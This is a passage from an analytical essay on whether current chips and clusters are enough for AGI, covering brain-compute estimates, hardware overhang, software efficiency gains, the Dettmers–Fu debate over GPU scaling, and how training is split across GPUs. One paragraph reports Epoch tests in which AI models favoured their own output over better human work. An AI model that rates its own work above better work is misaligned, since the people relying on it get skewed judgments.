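Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, thinks the comparison with language models is misleading. As Byrnes summarizes the objection, compressed memories take more arithmetic to use, so a machine can't meet both the lowest estimate for memory and the lowest estimate for computing. Cannell expects training an AGI to take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 seems to get ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the cortex does, which is hard to explain if the brain uses extra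 storage to save on arithmetic. But that figure assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to a human thought lasting a third of a second, and neither writer has a firm way to measure that.

Byrnes also doubts that a thinking machine has to read its whole memory for each thought. For example, someone looking at a painting may not connect it with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. In his view, most memories stay dormant until an active thought points to them. He takes this as a reason to worry less about the von Neumann bottleneck. This is only partly reassuring, because following pointers requires scattered memory access, which wastes a GPU's bandwidth.

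### Counting links instead

In *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), the research group AI Impacts measured the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a graph that a machine follows each second. The group prefers this unit because communication uses a lot of the brain's energy and tissue, and because spikes are easier to count than "operations", since nobody knows in detail how the brain represents what it computes.

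AI Impacts treated neurons as nodes, synapses as links, and each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses that each carry between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, the brain performs 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The fastest computer on this measure in 2014, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 23 trillion.

Memory bandwidth limits a B200 to following about 250 billion scattered links per second. Matching the brain would therefore take between 72 and 2,560 B200s, even if the network between them caused no delay. Storing the links would take more, because 180 trillion links at eight bytes each would fill the memory of 8,000 B200s.

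Measured results support the same conclusion. In November 2025, Nvidia set a record of about 410 trillion TEPS with a cluster of 8,192 H100s, the GPU generation before the B200. The table shows how many human brains one B200 and this cluster would each equal on each estimate, using peak speeds for arithmetic.

| Estimate | One brain | One B200 | 8,192 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 trillion instructions/s | 22 | 81,000 |
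| Carlsmith, central figure | 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | 2 | 8,100 |
| Carlsmith, range from counting spikes | 10 to 100,000 trillion FLOP/s | 0.02 to 225 | 81 to 810,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 100 trillion FLOP/s | 22 | 81,000 |
| AI Impacts | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS | 0.0004 to 0.014 | 0.6 to 23 |

So the same cluster equals thousands of brains in arithmetic but somewhere between two-thirds of a brain and 23 brains in links followed.

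The cost of following links has also fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 the group estimated that a brain's worth of TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. Its best guess was that the price would fall tenfold every four years and drop below $100 within seven to fourteen years. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, Nvidia's cluster costs about $20,000 an hour, or $900 to $32,000 per brain. On that estimate, the price fell roughly fivefold in ten years, while AI Impacts expected it to fall about 300-fold.

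This is some of the best evidence for Goertzel's complaint that hardware has developed to suit arithmetic. But it applies most directly to a machine that copies the brain's wiring spike by spike. Byrnes's point about the pocket calculator holds for links as well as for arithmetic. Language models do many things that brains do, using dense matrices. AI Impacts also had to assume that one spike carries about as much information as one traversal, and that the shape of the graph makes little difference, even though a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 links and a node in the benchmark has 32.

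### What a brain estimate leaves out

Hardware that matches the brain's speed is enough only if its software is as efficient as the brain's. Byrnes's main worry about his own estimate is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it by using more computing power. In that case, the first AGI could need thousands of times more computing power than a brain.

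AGI could also need less computing power than the human brain, because evolution did not shape people to write code or do physics. Chess once seemed to test the whole intellect, but Byrnes estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers can play it better than any person. For comparison, a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Byrnes also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that a mind no cleverer than a crow might well outdo people at science if it were designed for the task. Nobody could have worked out how much computing power chess requires by scanning a brain, and the same may be true of science.

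The larger gap is training, because figures in FLOP/s cover the computing needed to run a mind that already knows things, but not the computing it needed to learn them. A person who learns for a billion seconds, about 31 years, at Carlsmith's 1,000 trillion FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ operations. One B200 would need 14 years for that at peak speed, and the cluster of 8,192 H100s would need a day and a half. OpenAI probably used about twenty times as many operations to train GPT-4.

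But human childhood may be a poor guide to machine learning. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. At Byrnes's 100 trillion FLOP/s, the H100 cluster could train an AGI in about two hours if the ratio were 20, but would need 3,700 years if it were 300 million.

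Existing machines are probably fast enough to run a human-level mind, if someone finds suitable software, but estimates of the computing power needed to create one differ by a factor of more than ten million. Finding the right design takes additional computing power, because researchers have to train many systems that don't work.

### The hardware overhang

If existing machines are powerful enough for AGI and only the software is missing, there is a "hardware overhang", or compute overhang. The main consequence is that whoever found the software could immediately run it on chips already bought for other purposes, in many copies or at many times human speed. Some people in AI have argued that it is therefore safer to build AGI early, before more chips accumulate. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff "due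 to less of a compute overhang". Byrnes thinks this argument came too late, because if a gaming PC is enough to run AGI, the overhang is already enormous and hurrying can't prevent it.

The stock of machines has grown a great deal since. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and costs, judged that the computers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That estimate is for agents of the present kind. There is an overhang for a different kind of AGI only if the same chips suit it, and Goertzel denies that they do. In his view, the world could have far more capacity for matrix arithmetic than it needs and still be short of the hardware his designs require.

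An overhang is hard to observe before someone finds the software, but researchers can look for past ones. OpenAI used about the same amount of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. So the machines that trained GPT-3 could have trained a much better model, but developers did not yet know how.

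They may also have lacked the data. Developers often train small models on text that larger ones produced, and estimates of the computing used to train a small model usually leave out what went into the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from with 3% of the training computation, but someone had to train the larger model first. A lack of computing power therefore explains part of what looks in hindsight like a lack of ideas.

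### How fast software reduces the need for hardware

Both ideas and chips have made AI much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

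Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold per year, but the rate slows to about 5-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that no competitor offers. Some of the early fall would then come from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

Better chips account for a modest share of the fall in AI's price. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI's price fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing growth rates, as their figures for electricity imply, computing became cheaper by about 1.5-fold per year, which leaves roughly 8.5-fold per year for software, competition and everything else. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold per year overall. They tried to isolate the effect of software by looking only at open models, which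 any company can offer, to remove the effects of competition, and then dividing by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold per year. The two studies use different data, so their numbers don't match exactly, but in both of them chips explain less of the fall than other causes do.

These prices are for using a model. For training one, Epoch AI's best guess is that better software cuts the computing needed to reach a given ability about 10-fold per year, with a plausible range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The range is wide because companies seldom publish how much computing they used. Benchmarks also go out of date too quickly for long comparisons, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on them.

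If the best guess is right, three years of software progress are equivalent to a thousandfold increase in hardware. A project that needs 1,000 times more computing than it can afford might therefore only have to wait, provided its software improves as quickly as language models did. Goertzel's group can't count on that, because the thousands of people who improve language models aren't working on metagraphs.

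### Do good ideas need big machines to show their worth?

Software progress may depend on hardware. Epoch AI describes experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the neural networks researchers often used for language before transformers. With 10¹⁵ operations of training, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as a transformer to do equally well, and with 30 times as much training, it needed 26 times as much. If that trend continued to the size of modern models, the transformer's advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, while smaller inventions added little.

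The researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to get the largest figure, partly because they were short of computing power themselves. But the pattern supports Goertzel's premise, previously based on one historical precedent, that a good design can look mediocre until it runs on enough hardware.

Small tests are still useful. The transformer was already six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations, which a B200 can perform in half a second. Someone with only a cheap computer could have noticed that it was better, though not how large its advantage would become. A similar pair of measurements showing that Hyperon's advantage over another method grows with the size of the machine would be much stronger evidence than the history of neural networks. Large machines also expose bad ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many changes "look good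 at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### What existing machines did in 2026

Existing hardware has already run systems that do some of the work people expected of AGI. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on since 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped to solve other long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. The model is strongest in mathematics. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it set a record on their combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on programming.

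Some observers think AGI is nearly here on existing hardware. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that can match most human experts at most kinds of mental work done on a computer, which excludes physical work and most dealings with other people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that definition, but adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

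Epoch AI's tests on its own work show where some of those gaps are. In an October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements. They think benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because test-makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test.

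In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Still, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index.

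These failures are hard to blame on a shortage of FLOP/s. A model that picks its own work over better work would probably do the same on a faster chip. Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ by 17 points on real tasks, which suggests that how developers train them matters a good deal. More computing power might still help indirectly, by allowing longer training on realistic work or more attempts at each task.

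The results weaken the broad claim that common hardware is the wrong kind for AGI. GPUs and the software developed for them have supported research-level mathematics, and it is not obvious that a graph chip would fix the remaining faults. A narrower claim, that GPUs make AGI more expensive than it needs to be, could still be true.

### Is research short of computing power or of ideas?

AI companies behave as though they are short of computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing 4-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Some of this computing serves customers, so the spending alone doesn't show that a lack of chips is limiting research. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats more computing, for both training and use, as the main cause of progress.

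An experiment to test how research depends on computing could give one group of researchers more chips and another more colleagues, then compare their progress. Using AI systems that did research themselves would be close to adding colleagues, but in October 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet automate AI research.

Even a clear speed-up from AI systems that do research would be hard to interpret. If they doubled the pace of progress, that would suggest that a shortage of labour and ideas had been limiting it to some extent. But these systems need GPUs to produce ideas, so a company with fewer chips might not get the same speed-up.

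Opinions differ on how far automated research could go without more hardware. AI systems might find many more software gains without larger machines if most gains come from better data, but progress will still have to wait for larger training runs if they come from ideas that help only at scale. Epoch AI's essay on software progress leans towards the second view, because researchers would probably have found large gains that need no extra computing by now. It also acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Some research also has to be done in sequence, and a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that this could slow progress even once AI does all the work.

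### Goertzel's reply

Against such results, Goertzel argues in his OpenBGI essay that ten times the training compute now yields only twofold gains on benchmarks and does not produce the generalisation that AGI needs.

The first half of this is a weaker objection than it sounds. If software really cuts the computing needed 10-fold per year, developers can get the equivalent of ten times the training compute every year without buying new chips, which by his own ratio would double performance annually. Returns that are poor per operation can still be good per dollar or per year, as long as operations keep getting cheaper or more effective.

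The second half is more serious. Models that reuse existing ideas and can't tell which of their findings matter are failing roughly as Goertzel would predict. But finding a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years is hard to describe as repeating the training data, even if people helped and software checked the steps. A defender of Goertzel could answer that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a program can check a proof and give the system immediate feedback. Most of Epoch's tasks have no such checker.

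If Goertzel is right about scaling, bigger clusters of GPUs running bigger language models won't bring AGI, and the enormous surplus of arithmetic in the table is irrelevant. The question would then be whether his own designs can get enough of the kind of computing they need. That can't be judged from the brain's TEPS figure, because a synapse is a very small part of a thought, whereas one link in an Atomspace can represent a whole statement, so a metagraph might need far fewer links than a brain has synapses. MORK's developers want to fit a billion atoms on one workstation, so at least for their next stage of testing, they already have the hardware they need but are still working on the software.

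## Are chips close to the end of their improvement?

AI chips are still improving, but much of their recent gain has come from steps engineers can take only a few times. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that engineers have nearly run out of those steps and that AGI will therefore never arrive. Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego replied within about a week that developers waste most of the computing power they already have.

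### Dettmers's case

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the premise that computation is physical, so a chip has to gather data from a distance before it can compute with it. Dettmers says smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for computing, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, he says, a processor's caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that need the data. He says a designer could easily fit 10 million trillion FLOP/s on one chip, but memory could never supply it with enough data.

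The energy needed to fetch data from memory supports the general point. The delay in a bare wire grows with the square of its length, because its resistance and capacitance both grow with length. Designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay closer to proportional to length.

He then argues that the transformer is already close to the best design for such hardware. One part of it computes on local data, and another, called attention, brings in relevant data from further away. He expects only small gains from changing either.

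Another premise is that steady progress in a mature field takes exponentially growing resources, because new ideas overlap with old ones and each experiment costs more than the last. Particle physics is his example. AI was an exception for years because GPUs also improved exponentially, so roughly steady spending produced steady progress.

That escape has closed, in his view, because GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Since then, he says, Nvidia and its rivals have added features that each work once:

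- 16-bit numbers
- Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step
- high-bandwidth memory
- a unit that copies blocks of data without tying up the GPU's threads
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

He thought that better ways of connecting GPUs within a rack would run out in 2026 or 2027, and that scaling had one or perhaps two years left before it became physically infeasible. More intelligent machines would not keep scaling going, because they would still have to wait for engineers to develop, manufacture and test better memory.

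Dettmers also defines AGI more broadly than most people in the debate, requiring it to do economically useful physical work through robots or other machines. He expects robots to have a limited impact because data about the physical world is expensive to collect, and because the jobs that factories have not yet automated, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, are not worth much. This part of his case does not depend on GPUs, and someone could accept it while still expecting AI to do all human mental work.

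### Fu's reply

Fu also leads work on kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that large training runs, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He also calls models "a lagging indicator", because the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

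DeepSeek published enough detail for anyone to check the training figure:

1. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight. Its 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. The main training run took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Each GPU averaged about 343 trillion operations per second.
3. The GPU was the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, so it reached 17% of the peak.

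This count leaves out the arithmetic inside attention. Including it would bring the result closer to Fu's 20%. But measured against the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the same run's utilisation is 35%. Utilisation looks low partly because 8-bit numbers doubled the theoretical maximum while the network and other parts of the system did not speed up to match. Dettmers could cite this run as an example of chips that can do arithmetic faster than the rest of the machine can supply the data.

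Fu's headroom is still large. Suppose engineers double utilisation to 40%, train with 4-bit numbers and replace each H800 with a B200:

**2 (utilisation) × 2 (4-bit numbers) × 2.3 (newer chip) ≈ 9**

Each chip would then do about nine times as much useful work. Better software and lower precision account for a factor of four, less than the roughly tenfold gain Together AI expects from matching software to hardware. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 49 times as many as the 2,048 DeepSeek used, so the total increase in useful work would be about 440-fold.

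That is enough for several years of growth, but most of it can happen only once. Utilisation can rise at most fivefold from 20%, the move from 8 bits to 4 is a single step, and the larger cluster costs more money. Fu's figures are good evidence against the claim that scaling had a year or two left, but they do little to show that chips will keep improving after that.

Low utilisation is weaker evidence of waste when a chip runs a trained model. A B200 serving 20 users uses only about 7% of its 16-bit arithmetic capacity because its memory bandwidth is already fully used. Tidier code won't help much there, so the software has to do more work with each byte it reads. Speculative decoding, which Fu is working on, does this by having a small model guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass over its weights. If it accepts four tokens per pass, it reads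 the weights a quarter as often.

### Where the two agreed

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about how much GPUs could improve, but they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both also expected chips to become more varied.

They were equally enthusiastic about AI agents. Fu thought agents had become good enough to help with GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest code to write. He compared managing agents to managing interns. Dettmers thinks agents should write more than 90% of all code and text. He says an AI model wrote more than 95% of his essay against AGI from his dictation.

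The conversation also covered alternatives to the transformer, including state-space models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. Dettmers's essay had said that such changes to attention could bring only minimal gains. But Alibaba's large model Qwen3.5 already benefits from one, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a set of tests by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Some of the model's layers replace attention with a method whose memory needs do not grow with the length of a conversation. Dettmers considers memory the scarcest resource, so this counts against the idea that the ordinary transformer is near a physical limit.

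### Speed per watt and per dollar

A fair test of Dettmers's claim about GPUs has to separate the effect of lower precision from other improvements. The table does this for four generations of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, using the company's published peak speeds and power ratings.

| GPU | Power (watts) | 16-bit FLOP/s per watt (billions) | FLOP/s per watt at lowest precision (billions) | Memory bandwidth per watt (billion bytes/s) |
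|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 417 | 417 (16-bit) | 3.0 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 780 | 780 (16-bit) | 5.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1,410 | 2,830 (8-bit) | 4.8 |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 8.0 |

At its lowest precision, the B200 does 22 times as much arithmetic per watt as the V100. Lower precision accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining 5.4-fold gain is ordinary improvement of about 27% per year. The V100 already had 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, which make up half of Dettmers's list, so those features cannot explain the 5.4-fold gain. They also arrived before the year in which he says GPUs peaked.

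Epoch AI found a similar rate in its data on more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. Each year, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold while their power needs and hardware costs doubled, so computing per watt and per dollar rose by 25%.

Dettmers's claim was about cost, which is harder to check because Nvidia does not publish a price list. If a V100 cost $10,000, an H100 $30,000 and a B200 $35,000, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 2.6-fold from the V100 to the H100 and almost doubled from the H100 to the B200. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only a quarter in the first step and doubled in the second. On these rough prices, Dettmers was wrong about 16-bit speed but nearly right about memory bandwidth until the B200 arrived.

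Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar across all AI chips sold using Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the bits leaves its score unchanged, so the measure doesn't count lower precision as an improvement in performance.

The B200 fits Dettmers's account better than its predecessors do. It has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's, and Nvidia's supplier makes the B200 and H100 with versions of the same manufacturing process. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed but uses twice the silicon and 1.4 times the power, so each piece is only about 14% faster than the H100's.

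### Which gains can engineers repeat?

#### Number precision

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision because small rounding errors in billions of weights tend to average out. BF16, the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, covers a wider range than the older 16-bit format but records fewer digits. FP8 and FP4 are the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In Nvidia's version of FP4, a number's size can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, and each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them to bring them into the right range.

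Shorter numbers take up less memory and bandwidth, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more circuits fit on a chip. Halving the bits therefore raises both limits in the roofline model, which few other improvements do. Early reductions in length brought large gains. ALLPCB, an electronics website, reports that 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

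Lowering numerical precision is the best example of an improvement that runs out. Only two halvings remain between four bits and one, and a one-bit weight can take just two values. Dettmers, who helped develop low-precision methods that millions of people use, believes 4-bit formats are close to the best possible. He says that going further would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He left the field partly because of diminishing returns.

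A metagraph search gains almost nothing from lower precision, because software can round a weight, but rounding an address would lead to a different atom. Between the H100 and the B200, peak arithmetic speed at the lowest available precision rose 4.5-fold, while the maximum number of scattered links a chip can follow per second rose only 2.4-fold, from about 105 billion to 250 billion.

#### Packaging

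The machines that print chips can expose an area of about 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 fills 814 of them. To build a larger GPU, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon in the B200 with a connection fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. It plans to join four in a later product, Rubin Ultra.

Engineers can repeat this step, but each extra piece costs money and uses power, so repeating it raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar or per watt. The main saving comes from moving data a few millimetres inside a package rather than through a cable.

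#### Stacked memory

Memory makers can add layers to each stack and widen its connection to the processor. Memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 trillion bytes per second on Nvidia's H100 to 8 trillion on the B200, and Nvidia gives 22 trillion for Rubin, which it introduced in 2026. Dettmers accepts that memory can still improve but expects progress to be slow. Heat limits the height of a stack, and only so many stacks fit around the edge of a chip. According to ALLPCB, bandwidth has historically doubled about every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed has doubled about every 2.3 years.

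Graph programs benefit most from better memory. If Rubin also fetches 32 bytes at a time, it could follow up to 690 billion scattered links per second, nearly three times as many as the B200.

Adding memory can increase the space for users' conversations by a larger percentage than the memory itself, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, which fill 800 billion bytes at half a byte each. Eight B200s hold about 1,440 billion bytes, which leaves 640 billion for stored data about users' conversations. With 50% more memory, 1,360 billion would be left, or just over twice as much. Quilici and colleagues measured nearly that effect when they compared the B200 with the B300, a version with 50% more memory. Eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens of conversation in fast memory, compared with 22 million for eight B200s. But the B300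 also costs more, and the two performed about equally well per dollar.

#### Links across a rack

GPUs in older servers communicated quickly only within groups of eight. Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs with links many times faster than an ordinary data-center network. This helps with large models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights fill 1,400 billion of the 1,440 billion bytes of GPU memory in an eight-GPU B200 server, leaving too little memory for the other data needed to run the model. An NVL72 rack has about 13,000 billion bytes.

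Chips can be linked in larger groups. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the smallest pods of Google's seventh-generation TPU link 256 chips and hold 50 terabytes of memory, and that larger pods link up to 9,216 chips. So Dettmers's prediction that rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027 looks too early. But the benefit is greatest when a model first fits inside one group, and larger groups add less after that.

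Racks do not always give better value, either. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, ordinary eight-GPU servers delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's racks on the model MiniMax M3. The software that sends each request to the right GPU could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the kernels for spreading this model across a whole rack.

### What newer chips did for AI agents in 2026

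AI agents put heavy demands on memory because they build up long histories and reread them at every step. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The faster growth came largely from newer chips, and Epoch expects it to slow.

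Both figures include the growing number of chips, so neither measures how much an individual chip improved. The ratio between them is more informative, since it means that for each unit of 8-bit arithmetic, the world's stock of AI chips could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Looking only at FLOP/s would miss this gain, as would assuming that GPUs stopped improving in 2018. The expected slowdown is consistent with Dettmers's view that such gains run out, but a forecast is not evidence that they already have.

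Tests of particular chips show larger gains. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 with 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5. Some of that gap may exist because engineers put most of their effort into software for newer chips. The testers say this happened with Kimi K3, which nobody had tuned properly for the H100's generation.

Nvidia claims even larger gains for Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Rubin rack handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the company's previous rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. No single chip specification improved by close to 30-fold. Ratios that large can arise when a test requires a response speed that the older machine can barely reach, because it can then serve very few users at once. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that Rubin led on MLPerf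 Endpoints, an industry benchmark.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, sets a required speed for each agent and counts how many agents a machine can serve per megawatt. It divides by power because electricity increasingly limits how much AI companies can run. This measure is more useful than peak FLOP/s, though the result depends on the chosen speed.

The same tests support Fu's view that existing chips have room to improve through software. Before August 21, 2026, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Then programmers improved vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and the B200 moved ahead without any change to the chip. In one setup for MiniMax M3, the system found only 29% of the reusable text in its memory, although 96% was possible. Each of the four GPUs kept its own quarter of the stored conversations, so a 300,000-token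 session sent to the wrong GPU had to start again.

AI had also not reached the plateau that Dettmers suspected at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's combined index of AI ability in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The score does not show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, and the later end of Dettmers's forecast is still a year away.

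### What if chips stopped improving?

Developers have wanted about four times as much computing each year. With chips improving by 25% per year, their spending has to grow 3.2-fold per year to meet that demand. If Dettmers is right and computing per dollar stops rising, their spending would have to grow fourfold per year. After five years without improvement, a dollar would buy a third as much computing as it otherwise would. A developer whose computing power normally grew fourfold per year would then be about ten months behind.

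Spending cannot grow that fast for long. Epoch AI notes that companies already invest almost $1 trillion per year in AI, and that building computing capacity faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. Once budgets level off, gains of 25% per year would take ten years to cut the cost of computing to a tenth. Software improvements have recently delivered a similar saving in one or two years, so a stall in software would slow AI much more than a stall in chips.

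The best models could also become more expensive to use before chips stop improving. Epoch AI warns that demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of computing, which would raise their price. It expects most users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which would soon be as capable as today's best.

Dettmers's own research shows how much software can achieve on modest hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how he raised a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 0% to 24%. Much of the gain came from simple repairs. For example, when the model misspelled a function's name, his software looked up the closest match, which alone raised the score to 7%. His team later built a coding agent, starting with 32 GPUs and ending with 96. Their method can train a model to match its larger teacher on a particular collection of code,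 using data that takes 19 GPU-days to generate. As with DistilBERT, someone still had to train the teacher first.

A halt in chip progress would therefore make AGI slower or more expensive to reach. It would rule AGI out only if software also stopped improving and existing machines were too weak, but most estimates based on the brain suggest that existing machines are powerful enough. Dettmers's claim that AGI will never happen relies at least as much on his doubts about new ideas and robots as on his account of GPUs.

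Slower gains in arithmetic speed might even benefit designs like Hyperon. If chipmakers can no longer double their advertised speeds by using fewer bits per number, they will have more reason to compete on memory and links, which account for most of the time a metagraph search takes.

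## What can large server farms do, and where do they stop helping?

A developer who can't get a faster chip can buy more chips of the same kind. This has worked very well for neural networks, because software can divide their training among thousands of GPUs and keep most of them in use. A graph is much harder to divide, although a GPU cluster now holds the record for one kind of graph search.

### How thousands of chips train one network

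Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights. These effects, one number per weight, make up the gradient. The steps must run in order because each starts from the weights the last one produced. But each step involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, which can be divided among many chips.

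The simplest approach is to split the data. Every GPU holds a full copy of the weights and works on different text. The GPUs then average their gradients so all the copies change in the same way. They can do this by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring, where each GPU adds its own numbers to a piece before sending it on. A model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 16 billion bytes. Each GPU in the ring sends about 28 billion bytes if there are eight GPUs and about 32 billion if there are 8,000, so the traffic per GPU hardly grows with the cluster.

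Suppose each GPU is a B200 that processes 50,000 tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, its share of the calculation takes about 2.7 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Sending 32 billion bytes through a typical network port, at 50 billion bytes per second, takes 0.64 seconds. Much of that time doesn't lengthen the step, because the GPU can send results for some layers while it is still calculating others.

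Larger models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers also split the layers. One group of GPUs holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and data flows through them as on an assembly line. Later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, the software cuts each batch into small portions and feeds them in one after another. With S groups and M portions, the share of time each group spends idle is:

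**idle share = (S − 1) / (M + S − 1)**

Eight groups would be idle 88% of the time with a single portion, but only 11% with 56.

Engineers can split the matrices too. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of a matrix's columns, each multiplies the same input by its own columns and gets an eighth of the output. The GPUs have to combine their results a few times in every layer, so engineers usually split matrices only within a server or rack, where the links are fastest. A cluster of 8,192 GPUs might split each matrix eight ways, divide the layers into eight groups, and run 128 copies of the model on different data.

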